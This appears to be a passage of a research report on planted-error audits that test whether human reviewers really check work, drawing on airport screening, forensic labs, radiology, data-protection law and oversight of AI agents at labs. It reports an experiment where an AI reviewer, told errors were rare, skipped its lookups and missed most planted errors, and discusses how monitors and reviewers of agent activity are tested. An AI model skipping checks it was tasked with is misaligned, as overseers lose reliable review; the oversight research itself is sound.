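Physical evidence is harder to contain. If a laboratory sent a volunteer's fingerprints or DNA to a national crime database, they could turn up in a real investigation. Houston has a different safeguard for each kind of evidence:

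- **Fingerprints:** The laboratory registers volunteers' prints under false names in a local database. It uses only property and nonviolent crimes for these tests, because its rules don't require national searches for them.
- **DNA:** Analysts must compare unknown profiles with an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples, which stops test profiles from reaching the national database.
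- **Bullets and cartridge cases:** The quality staff copy the packaging that the police use after entering evidence in the national ballistics database, but skip the entry itself.

These safeguards also limit what the tests cover. The DNA tests, for example, can't show whether staff would handle a national database search correctly.

The organisers also need a reliable record of what they planted. Houston's staff mark some bullets with ultraviolet ink, which examiners can't see during their work. In 12 comparisons, someone had forgotten the mark or it had rubbed off, and nobody could establish the right answer afterwards. In another case, an analyst correctly found methamphetamine in what should have been pure cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

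An organisation that plants errors in AI output could keep each altered item in a separate copy and restore the original as soon as the reviewer decides. If it released the altered item and corrected it later, a colleague might copy a false dose into a patient's record before the correction. Hidden instructions also need to be removed, because another AI tool that reads the file might follow them.

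### Penalties and rewards

People who face punishment for failing tests have a reason to learn what tests look like. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might search for signs of a projection instead of for weapons, which would raise their scores without making them better at finding a real gun. Managers can have a similar incentive if high scores make them look good. In 2018, TSA began to judge its regional and airport directors partly on how closely their local results matched those of the headquarters teams. This gives directors a reason to keep local tests secret, because tests that screeners recognise would widen the gap between the two sets of results.

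Extra training is a milder consequence than dismissal, and it makes sense if the person failed for lack of skill. It is less likely to help someone who knows how to check but didn't bother or had too little time.

At the Houston laboratory, an analyst who correctly reports a fake case gets a Starbucks gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. Analysts must explain what made them suspicious, and the quality staff use the answers to make later fake cases more convincing. Without a reward, an analyst who recognised a test might keep quiet and work on it more carefully than usual.

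The drawback is that the reward also encourages people to look for tests. Hundl and colleagues say it made analysts hyperaware of the programme. If the card were worth $10, an analyst who guessed at random would lose money, because only about one case in twenty is fake. But an analyst would gain on average by reporting any case with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being fake. A smaller reward or a larger penalty would discourage speculative reports, though it might also discourage some correct ones.

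## How to design a planted-error audit and read its results

Planted-error audits in airports and laboratories show what share of the planted errors staff caught, but usually not why they missed the rest. An organisation worried about rubber-stamping needs to know how many items its reviewers inspected, and an audit can estimate this too with a few additions to its design.

### Separating inspection from detection

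To catch a planted error, a reviewer normally has to inspect the item and then recognise the error. If i is the share of items that reviewers inspect, and d is the chance that they detect an error when they inspect the item containing it, then

catch rate = i × d

A catch rate of 60% could come from a team that inspects every item and detects 60% of the errors, or from a team that inspects 60% of items and detects every error in them. Training might help the first team, but the second probably needs more time or fewer items. Planting more errors of the same kind would make the estimate of the catch rate more precise, but it wouldn't show which kind of team produced it.

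The solution is to plant errors of two difficulty levels and have a control group review them too. Almost anyone who inspects the item will recognise an easy error, while a hard one takes specialist knowledge or careful comparison. The controls are similar reviewers who are forced to inspect the item, for example by having to copy the relevant figure from the source document before they can answer.

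Suppose the controls catch 95% of the easy plants, and reviewers doing their normal work catch 60%. Then

i = 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63

so the reviewers inspected about 63% of the items. If the same reviewers catch 30% of the hard plants, their chance of detecting a hard plant when they inspect it is 0.30/0.63, or about 47%. Out of every 100 hard plants, they skipped about 37, inspected and missed 33, and caught 30.

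The controls are necessary because people miss some errors even when they look for them. In simple laboratory searches for a clearly visible letter, they typically miss 5% to 10% of targets. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same faint targets repeatedly. An audit therefore needs many different hard-to-spot planted errors, because if it reuses the same five, the result will depend heavily on which five the organisers chose.

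The controls should also review the hard plants, to test the model. If they catch about 47% of them, the hard plants give about the same inspection rate as the easy ones, 63%. If they catch 70%, the hard plants imply that reviewers inspected only 43% of items (0.30/0.70), which contradicts the estimate from the easy ones. In that case, reviewers probably looked at many items just closely enough to catch the easy errors.

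### What the estimate assumes

The most important assumption is that reviewers can't catch an easy plant at a glance. If they can, some of the catches come from people who never inspected the item. With g as the chance of catching an easy plant at a glance, the formula becomes

catch rate = i × d + (1 − i) × g

If g is 30%, a catch rate of 60% means that reviewers inspected only 46% of items, not 63%.

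A planted error that is meant to be easy to catch should look normal until the reviewer opens the right document. A dose of 50 kilograms is a poor choice because reviewers can spot it without checking the patient's record. A dose of 50 mg works better if the record lists 5 mg and both doses are plausible. For a coding agent's `npm test` command, the error belongs in the script that the command runs. Organisers can test their planted errors by showing each one to a few people for three seconds, without the source document, and discarding any they spot.

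The estimate also assumes that reviewers inspect planted items as often as ordinary ones, which will be false if they recognise the tests. It may be false too for a reviewer who sensibly reads every command that deletes data and skips routine commands. In that case the auditor should report results for risky and routine items separately, because a combined average would understate how often the reviewer inspects risky items and overstate how often they inspect routine ones.

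Finally, the formula treats inspection as all or nothing, but people can also inspect an item partially. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a fault within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of faults in five minutes and 86% in ten. An audit result of "63% inspected" could therefore describe a team that checks every item too briefly.

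### How many errors to plant

A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 plants has a catch rate of 75%, but luck could have moved that figure a long way. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, runs from

[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of plants and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 15 out of 20, it runs from 53% to 89%.

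| Plants, with 75% caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% to 89% |
| 40 | 60% to 86% |
| 100 | 66% to 82% |
| 400 | 71% to 79% |

Twenty plants per reviewer are far too few to rank individuals. An organisation would need about 150 per reviewer to distinguish reliably between someone who catches 75% of errors and someone who catches 60%. Pooling results across reviewers gives a much more precise estimate. Anthropic's 1,053 testers blocked 143 dangerous commands, which gives an interval of about 12% to 16% for the catch rate.

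In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) calculated how many plants are needed to compare screeners, using 1.2 million projected weapons and 728 screeners at one European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. In the first six months, a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison, required 93 plants per screener, while 0.8 required 159 and 0.9 required 357. The researchers advise at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

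Three and a half years later, reaching the same three levels required 189, 324 and 728 plants. Screeners had improved, or had come to know the images, and the average catch rate had reached about 90%, which left little room for scores to differ. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when this happens.

Even a pooled result can look more precise than it is, because several planted errors caught by one careful reviewer are not independent evidence about the team. Lijo simulated a study of time savings in which 16 workers each did 15 tasks. The 95% intervals that treated the 240 tasks as independent contained the true value only 88% of the time. An analyst should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between reviewers. Adding reviewers will usually reduce that uncertainty more than giving each reviewer more planted errors.

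A reviewer who catches every planted error may still miss other errors. If a reviewer misses a share q of planted errors in the long run, the chance of missing none of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. This is known as the rule of three. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still be missing up to about 15% of such errors. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no misses.

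### Why rare faults get missed

People are more likely to miss things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the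 same cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

The radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence wasn't the only difference from the clinic. But they presumably had more reason to be careful there, where the patients seemed real. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half of the errors in screening.

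These figures show how the two-difficulty method can mislead. If the laboratory session had served as the control group, the formula would give 0.70/0.88, or 80%, as if the radiologists had skipped a fifth of the mammograms in the clinic. They had probably looked at all of them but wanted more evidence before raising an alarm. Controls who see a plant in every second item will likewise detect more than working reviewers would, so the reviewers will seem to have skipped items they inspected. It helps to keep plants fairly rare in the control group and to use easy plants that are unmistakably errors.

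*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′) did not consistently change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

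### When the audit changes the reviewers

Suppose a team reviews 500 items a week and 0.5% of them are faulty, an average of 2.5 real faults a week. Adding five planted faults triples the total to 7.5, or about 1.5% of items, and two-thirds of those faults are planted. The reviewers may become more alert as a result, and the audit would then raise the share of faults they catch, which is what it is meant to measure.

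Some evidence suggests that planted errors would help reviewers catch real ones. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners did better on a set of images with many banned objects, and kept doing better when the objects became rare again. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered extra targets through a search task and told people after each one that it had been there. In one of their experiments, people found 75.6% of the real targets with the extra targets present and 68.0% without them.

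But those plants raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, a far bigger change than from 0.5% to 1.5%. Evans and colleagues thought their own increase, from 0.3% to 1%, was too small to matter. The trend that Caruso and colleagues found across studies also implies a negligible effect for a one-point increase, though few of those studies tested rates below 1%. In a baggage-screening game, however, players found only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If reviewers of AI output are similar, a handful of plants could make them much more likely to catch a very rare kind of fault.

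The benefit may be limited to the kind of error planted. In another experiment by Becker and colleagues, people searched for both a T and an O. When every plant was a T, they got better at finding real Ts but not real Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that the plants drew people's eyes towards shapes like the commonly planted target but didn't make them look at more shapes overall, which may explain the result. If a hospital plants only wrong doses, its doctors may learn to check doses and little else.

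More catches can also come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe had students search for fuzzy discs that stood in for tumours, and compared two ways of using the same effort: having two people read each image, or having one person read it among enough planted targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. The planted targets raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, and d′ stayed about the same.

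To test whether planting errors itself raises the catch rate, an organisation can vary the number of plants. It might plant two errors a week one month and eight a week the next, and keep alternating. If reviewers catch a clearly larger share in the months with more plants, their catch rate without any plants is probably lower than the rate measured in the audit.

### An AI reviewer that skipped its checks

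Lijo also tested how a reviewer's beliefs about error rates affect checking. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results aren't direct evidence about people. But software logged every check, which let Lijo measure inspection and detection separately.

The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs with nine financial figures about three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The model could look up the companies' official accounts one line at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

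In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) were faulty. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it caught all 12 errors. When he told it that only 3% were faulty, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. Its catch rate of 25% was close to the share of briefs it checked (11 of 40). It corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, so it missed the other nine because it hadn't looked up the lines that would have exposed them.

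In a third version, Lijo also told the model to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but this didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

The model's decision to skip was reasonable given what it had been told, and a person's could be too. Lijo's theoretical model implies that a sensible reviewer's catch rate should fall as the AI improves. In his example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. The best policy lets faults through in about 0.85% of items, whatever the AI's fault rate above that level. The reviewer should therefore catch 92% of faults if 10% of items are faulty, but only 58% if 2% are. Below 0.85%, checking isn't worth the time. A manager who sees the catch rate fall should find out whether the AI has improved before blaming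 the reviewers, and ask them what error rate they expect.

### Choosing plants and counting false alarms

A catch rate applies only to faults like the ones planted. Reviewers with the catch rates from the emissions experiment (82% for typing errors, 31% for figures that broke the rules) would catch 72% of the planted faults if four in five were typing errors. They would catch only 41% of the real faults if those proportions were reversed in real work. To correct for this, the organisers can calculate a catch rate for each kind of fault and weight it by how common that kind is in real work.

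A log of past faults contains only those that somebody noticed, so it isn't enough to show how common each kind is. To include missed cases, Evans and colleagues used mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. An organisation can look for similar cases among complaints and corrections, or have an expert re-examine a random sample of approved items.

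The airport also sent testers through the checkpoint with real objects, so Buser and colleagues could check how well the planted images stood in for real threats. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also caught more of the real objects, but the catch rate was lower for the real objects, at 79%.

The audit must also count false alarms, which is difficult because items without a planted error may still have real faults. The airport's system recorded how often screeners rejected ordinary bags, but many of those bags did break a rule, such as the one on liquids. Somebody therefore has to examine a sample of the rejected items to find out how many were sound. It also helps to ask reviewers for a short reason when they reject something, and to count a catch only if the reason matches the planted error.

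Urging reviewers to be more vigilant can raise the catch rate without making them inspect more. When Sterchi and colleagues told screeners to flag bags more readily, eye tracking indicated that the instruction changed how they judged what they saw but not how often they failed to look at the weapon.

### Reviewers who ask another AI

A reviewer can paste an item into a chatbot, ask whether it contains any mistakes and follow the answer. If the chatbot finds the planted error, the audit records a catch, even though the reviewer may not have read the item.

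Whether this matters depends on what the approval is meant to certify. If the organisation only wants faults caught, the catch is genuine, though the organisation could run the chatbot itself and save the reviewer's time. If it wants an independent human check, the audit has given a false result. The chatbot may share the weaknesses of the AI that wrote the item, especially if both use the same model. It may also check less carefully if the reviewer tells it the draft is probably fine, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when told that errors were rare.

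The organisers can look for this by running every plant through the AI tools that staff are likely to use. They then compare reviewers' catch rates on the plants the tools find and the plants the tools miss, using sets that the controls catch equally often. Suppose the controls catch 95% of both sets, but working reviewers catch 90% of the errors the tools find and 20% of those the tools miss. The reviewers are probably relying on the tools, and the formula suggests that they inspected only about 21% of items in the second set themselves.

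Similar catch rates on both sets would be reassuring, but reviewers might be using a tool that the organisers didn't test. The sets also need updating whenever the tools improve. And a reviewer who asks a chatbot first and then reads the item will do well on both sets, as they should.

### An audit plan for one team

At a hypothetical insurer, eight people review AI-drafted letters telling customers how much their claims will pay. They handle 500 letters a week, and about 0.5% contain a fault. The insurer has told them that approving a letter certifies that they compared it with the claim file.

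The insurer tells the team that it will plant errors for six months and report results only for the team as a whole. It plants five a week on average, but varies the number at random so that nobody can relax after finding the fifth. The software never sends a letter with a planted error, and it reveals the error once the reviewer has decided.

Over 26 weeks, this gives 130 plants. In the 80 easy plants, the letter states a plausible amount that differs from the amount in the file. In the 50 hard plants, the letter deducts the wrong excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays), an error that reviewers can find only by checking the policy. Half of the easy plants are errors that the company's AI assistant misses.

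Four colleagues from another office serve as controls. Each reviews 300 letters, including 20 easy and 10 hard plants, and has to copy the amount and the excess from the original documents before deciding. At four minutes a letter, the four of them need 80 hours in total, which is probably the most time-consuming part of the audit. One letter in ten contains a plant, which is more than in normal work but far fewer than one in two.

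Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Easy plants caught | Hard plants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 76 of 80 (95%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Reviewers at work | 48 of 80 (60%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

The reviewers inspected an estimated 63% of letters, with a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 76%. When they inspected a letter with a hard plant, they had about a 47% chance of detecting it, close to the controls' 50%, so they seem to check competently when they inspect a letter. But the interval for the 47% is about 30% to 75%, and both intervals would be wider if the reviewers differ a lot from one another.

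The reviewers caught 26 of the 40 easy errors that the AI assistant finds and 22 of the 40 that it misses. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the insurer has no good evidence that the reviewers are passing the work to the assistant. They also rejected 390 of the 13,000 real letters. A claims specialist examined 100 of these rejections and found that 92 of the letters were sound, which implies a false alarm rate of about 2.8%. Blind rejections therefore explain only about one percentage point of the 60% catch rate.

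Each reviewer saw only about 16 plants, so the insurer doesn't rank the reviewers. At this rate, each reviewer would need nearly three years to see 93 plants, the number per person that gave only a rough comparison at the airport.

Before the audit, the insurer had decided to change the working conditions if the whole interval for the inspection rate fell below 80%, and it did. The insurer asks the reviewers why they skip files, makes the file open automatically beside each letter, and repeats the audit with new planted errors. If the true catch rate for easy planted errors rises from 60% to 75%, another six months of auditing would have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and a full year would have about a two in three chance.

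The insurer should also ask whether it needs every letter checked. At four minutes each, inspecting 500 letters takes 33 hours a week and can prevent at most 2.5 faulty letters on average, or about 13 hours of work per fault. If correcting a wrong letter usually costs less than paying for those 13 hours, the insurer could have people inspect only the letters about large claims and record that the others went out unchecked.

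## What laws and AI companies accept as proof of human review

The insurer in the last example chose to test its reviewers, which the law seldom requires. Under most rules on human review, organisations must appoint suitable people, train them and keep records. AI companies publish little about how well their own reviewers perform.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

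A deployer could document much of this with an appointment letter, a training certificate and a manual that explains the stop button. These documents show that a reviewer is able to inspect an output, but not that anyone did. The requirement on automation bias is especially easy to meet formally, because one slide in a training course can make people aware of the problem. But awareness may not help much, since warning people about the AI's bias made no difference in the essay-writing experiment described earlier.

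The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. Its rules are most specific for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The log must identify both people, but they could have confirmed the match without comparing the faces.

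The EU AI Act is stricter about testing software than about testing the people who oversee it. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions, according to *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), an analysis of 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. For many high-risk uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

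None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Regulators have therefore not yet had to decide what evidence satisfies Article 14.

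### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. If a person takes part in the decision, Article 22 may not apply, so a bank has a reason to say that people make its lending decisions.

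European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found too little evidence that this review had been more than symbolic.

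Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, tells organisations to train reviewers and to analyse how often, and why, they accept or reject the AI's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

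The second condition matters because routine agreement proves little by itself, as the approval rates for coding agents showed. In a draft published in 2020, the ICO suggested a more direct check, which it called "mystery shopping". This is in effect a planted-error test, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading data to see whether they disagree with the result.

The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention focuses more on working conditions, such as time pressure and how clearly the system presents its results. An organisation could document these with caseloads, staffing records and screenshots of the review interface. Such evidence, like a log of review times, can rule out proper review but can't prove that it happened.

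### Guidance for British public bodies

Some of the clearest advice on testing reviewers comes from guidance that isn't binding in the way a statute is. Yorke describes a UK government testing framework that recommends checking whether people can actually override a system, and whether users without technical training can spot invented facts, bias and irrelevant answers. An organisation would need outputs with known faults to run the second check properly.

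In an example from the same framework, an AI system passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of a sample of its outputs acceptable. This test works only if the reviewers inspect the sample, because a system would score 100% if they approved everything unread.

| Text | Responsible person | Training | Records | Override rates | Tests of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployer must assign someone | Required | Automatic logs | No | No |
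| EU guidelines on automated decisions | Needs authority to change the decision | Reviewer must be competent | Extent and stage of human involvement | No | No |
| ICO guidance | Needs authority to overrule the AI | Expected | Decisions and reasons | Yes | Suggested in the 2020 draft |
| UK guidance for public bodies | Transparency record names a role, not an individual | Recommended | Transparency record | Checks that overriding works, not how often people do it | Recommended |

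Another common promise is that people will review the outputs the AI is unsure about. Yorke tested how much that promise can vary by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight versions of the same set-up. Under a hypothetical rule, a person would review any answer with a confidence score below 0.99.

The rule's eight versions flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers for human review. In the version that flagged the fewest, about 31% of the answers that skipped review disagreed with the topics human coders had chosen. The model wrote out its reasoning first in that version, so the score may not have reflected its final answer. But an organisation using any of the eight versions could truthfully say that people review uncertain outputs. To judge that claim, a regulator would need to know what share of outputs people review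 and how many faults the rest contain.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they do badly.

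Green also argues that the policies can do harm. A government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. If a rule restricts only fully automated decisions, an agency can avoid it by adding a person who has little influence.

He proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed kind of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. A planted-error audit could supply part of that evidence, but a bad result would count against using the system, not just against the reviewers.

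In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are unreliable but doesn't consider oversight hopeless. Democracies have long distrusted officials and built institutions to limit the damage they can do. Laux proposes similar principles for AI oversight, including collective decisions, limited terms for overseers and transparency. Yorke partly defends flexible rules, arguing that organisations know their own tasks best, so letting them choose the tests is not itself a failure, provided they have to justify their choices.

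Green's claim about human ability is too broad if it covers every kind of review. The emissions experiment showed that whether human oversight works depends heavily on the kind of fault, which supports his demand for evidence about each use.

### How much agent activity people review

AI companies use large numbers of agents for their own research and programming, and people review very little of what those agents do. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, calculate from OpenAI's published figures that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 records of its internal coding agents' work went to a person for review.

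For Anthropic, they start from the 100,000 or so flagged records a week mentioned earlier, of which people review about 50. The software flags one or two records in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million a week in total. With the lower total, the share is

50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

and with the higher one it is half that. The inputs are rough and cover only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most, but even a tenfold error would leave the share at 0.001%.

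These figures cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also review an agent's work when they read its code before accepting it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes among the company's safeguards. People therefore probably look at a larger share of agent activity than these figures show, but Pistillo and colleagues don't estimate that share.

Reviewing a tiny share of records could be enough if the software reliably picks out the worst cases. Suppose one record in 10,000 contained a serious problem. There would then be at least 5,000 such records a week, and staff who chose 50 records at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one. The human check therefore depends almost entirely on the software's choice of records. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's system also filters and summarises the flagged records before people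 see any.

### What the companies have tested

Companies have tested their monitoring software more thoroughly than their human reviewers. Apollo has planted failures of varying severity in records of real agent activity to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a subsection on evaluations of its automated monitoring, but Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The companies may have tested their reviewers without publishing the results, but Apollo's researchers found no public test.

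Outsiders have had little chance to check how carefully Anthropic's staff read flagged records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Such a review can reveal weak arguments in a report, but it can't establish how carefully staff read the records.

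Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents among three things the company will measure. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams so they can verify its safety practices. Evaluators with that access could test the human reviewers directly.

### Apollo's two planted-flaw measures

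For routine review, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all agent activity. They would then measure the share of these flaws that both the monitoring software and the human reviewers miss.

The miss rate needs a careful definition, because filters or people can dismiss a flaw that the software has caught. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The software flags 90, automated filtering passes 70 of those on to people, and the people recognise 50. If a flaw counts as missed only when neither the software nor a person identified it, the miss rate is 10%. If a flaw counts as caught only when a person confirms it, the miss rate is 50%, because it also includes the 40 flaws that the software flagged but filters or people dismissed.

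Pistillo and colleagues describe the measure as the share that "neither AI monitors nor human personnel identify", which fits the first reading. They also say it should account for human reviewers' failures, which requires the second reading. On the first reading, the miss rate would stay at 10% even if reviewers dismissed every flag unread.

A company should also record the stage at which each flaw was caught or missed. In this example, reviewers caught 50 of the 70 flaws they received, or 71%. Better reviewers could catch at most 20 more, and the filter kept another 20 from reaching them at all. The overall miss rate doesn't show how many flaws were missed at each stage.

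The test would also be slow, because people review only about 50 records a week. If five planted flaws reached the reviewers each week, they would make up a tenth of the records people read, and collecting 100 results would take 20 weeks. Planting many more would speed up the test but make the reviewers' work less like their normal work.

The other measure is the share of planted flawed proposals that people override when they authorise major decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Pistillo and colleagues see a low share as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. They note that Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't said which.

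Such decisions are rare, so the results would be imprecise. If executives overrode all ten flawed proposals planted over a year, they could still be missing about a quarter of such flaws. Each convincing proposal might also take days to prepare and hours of senior staff time to assess. The proposed measure doesn't count false alarms.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long people take to review and fix a flagged problem. In one OpenAI incident, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person started reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Those times show that someone responded quickly to the flag, but not how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags.

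### Counting real defects afterwards

Planted flaws test reviewers only on problems that somebody thought to plant. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking real ones instead. A company would take random samples of work its AI systems produced, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped
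- what defects anyone found, and how serious they were
- whether each defect came to light during review, between review and release, or after release.

The company would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find. Comparing levels of review could show whether a detailed check lets fewer defects through than a quick glance.

The main weakness is that nobody knows how many defects remain. Suppose reviewers find 30 defects in a batch of code, and tests and users find another 20 over the next six months. The reviewers' catch rate is then at most 30/50, or 60%. If 20 more defects are still hidden, it is 30/70, or 43%. Recent batches will look better than old ones because people have had less time to find the defects in them, so the company should compare batches at the same age.

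Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes. If so, the least familiar kinds of AI error would be the most likely to go uncounted. They also expect companies to disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in scientific work, and about what counts as review.

Comparing defect rates across levels of review can also mislead, because companies usually review risky changes most closely. Carefully reviewed code might therefore have more defects after release than code that someone only glanced at. To measure the effect of detailed review, a company could randomly choose which changes of similar risk receive it.

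Chan and colleagues estimate that this metric would take companies the most effort of those they recommend for tracking oversight. A simpler metric uses software to measure how much time researchers spend on different activities, including reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that time doesn't capture mental effort, and the metric has the same limits as any other log of review time.

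Counting real defects also can't show how reviewers would handle a serious problem that hasn't happened yet, such as an agent sabotaging an experiment. Chan and colleagues propose a separate test in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage work in a closed test environment and measures how often its own oversight catches the attempt.

Tracking both planted flaws and real defects would reveal problems that neither measure shows alone. If reviewers catch 90% of planted flaws but half of the known real defects are found only after release, the planted flaws are probably too easy or of the wrong kind. The company could then model the next planted flaws on the real defects that reviewers missed.
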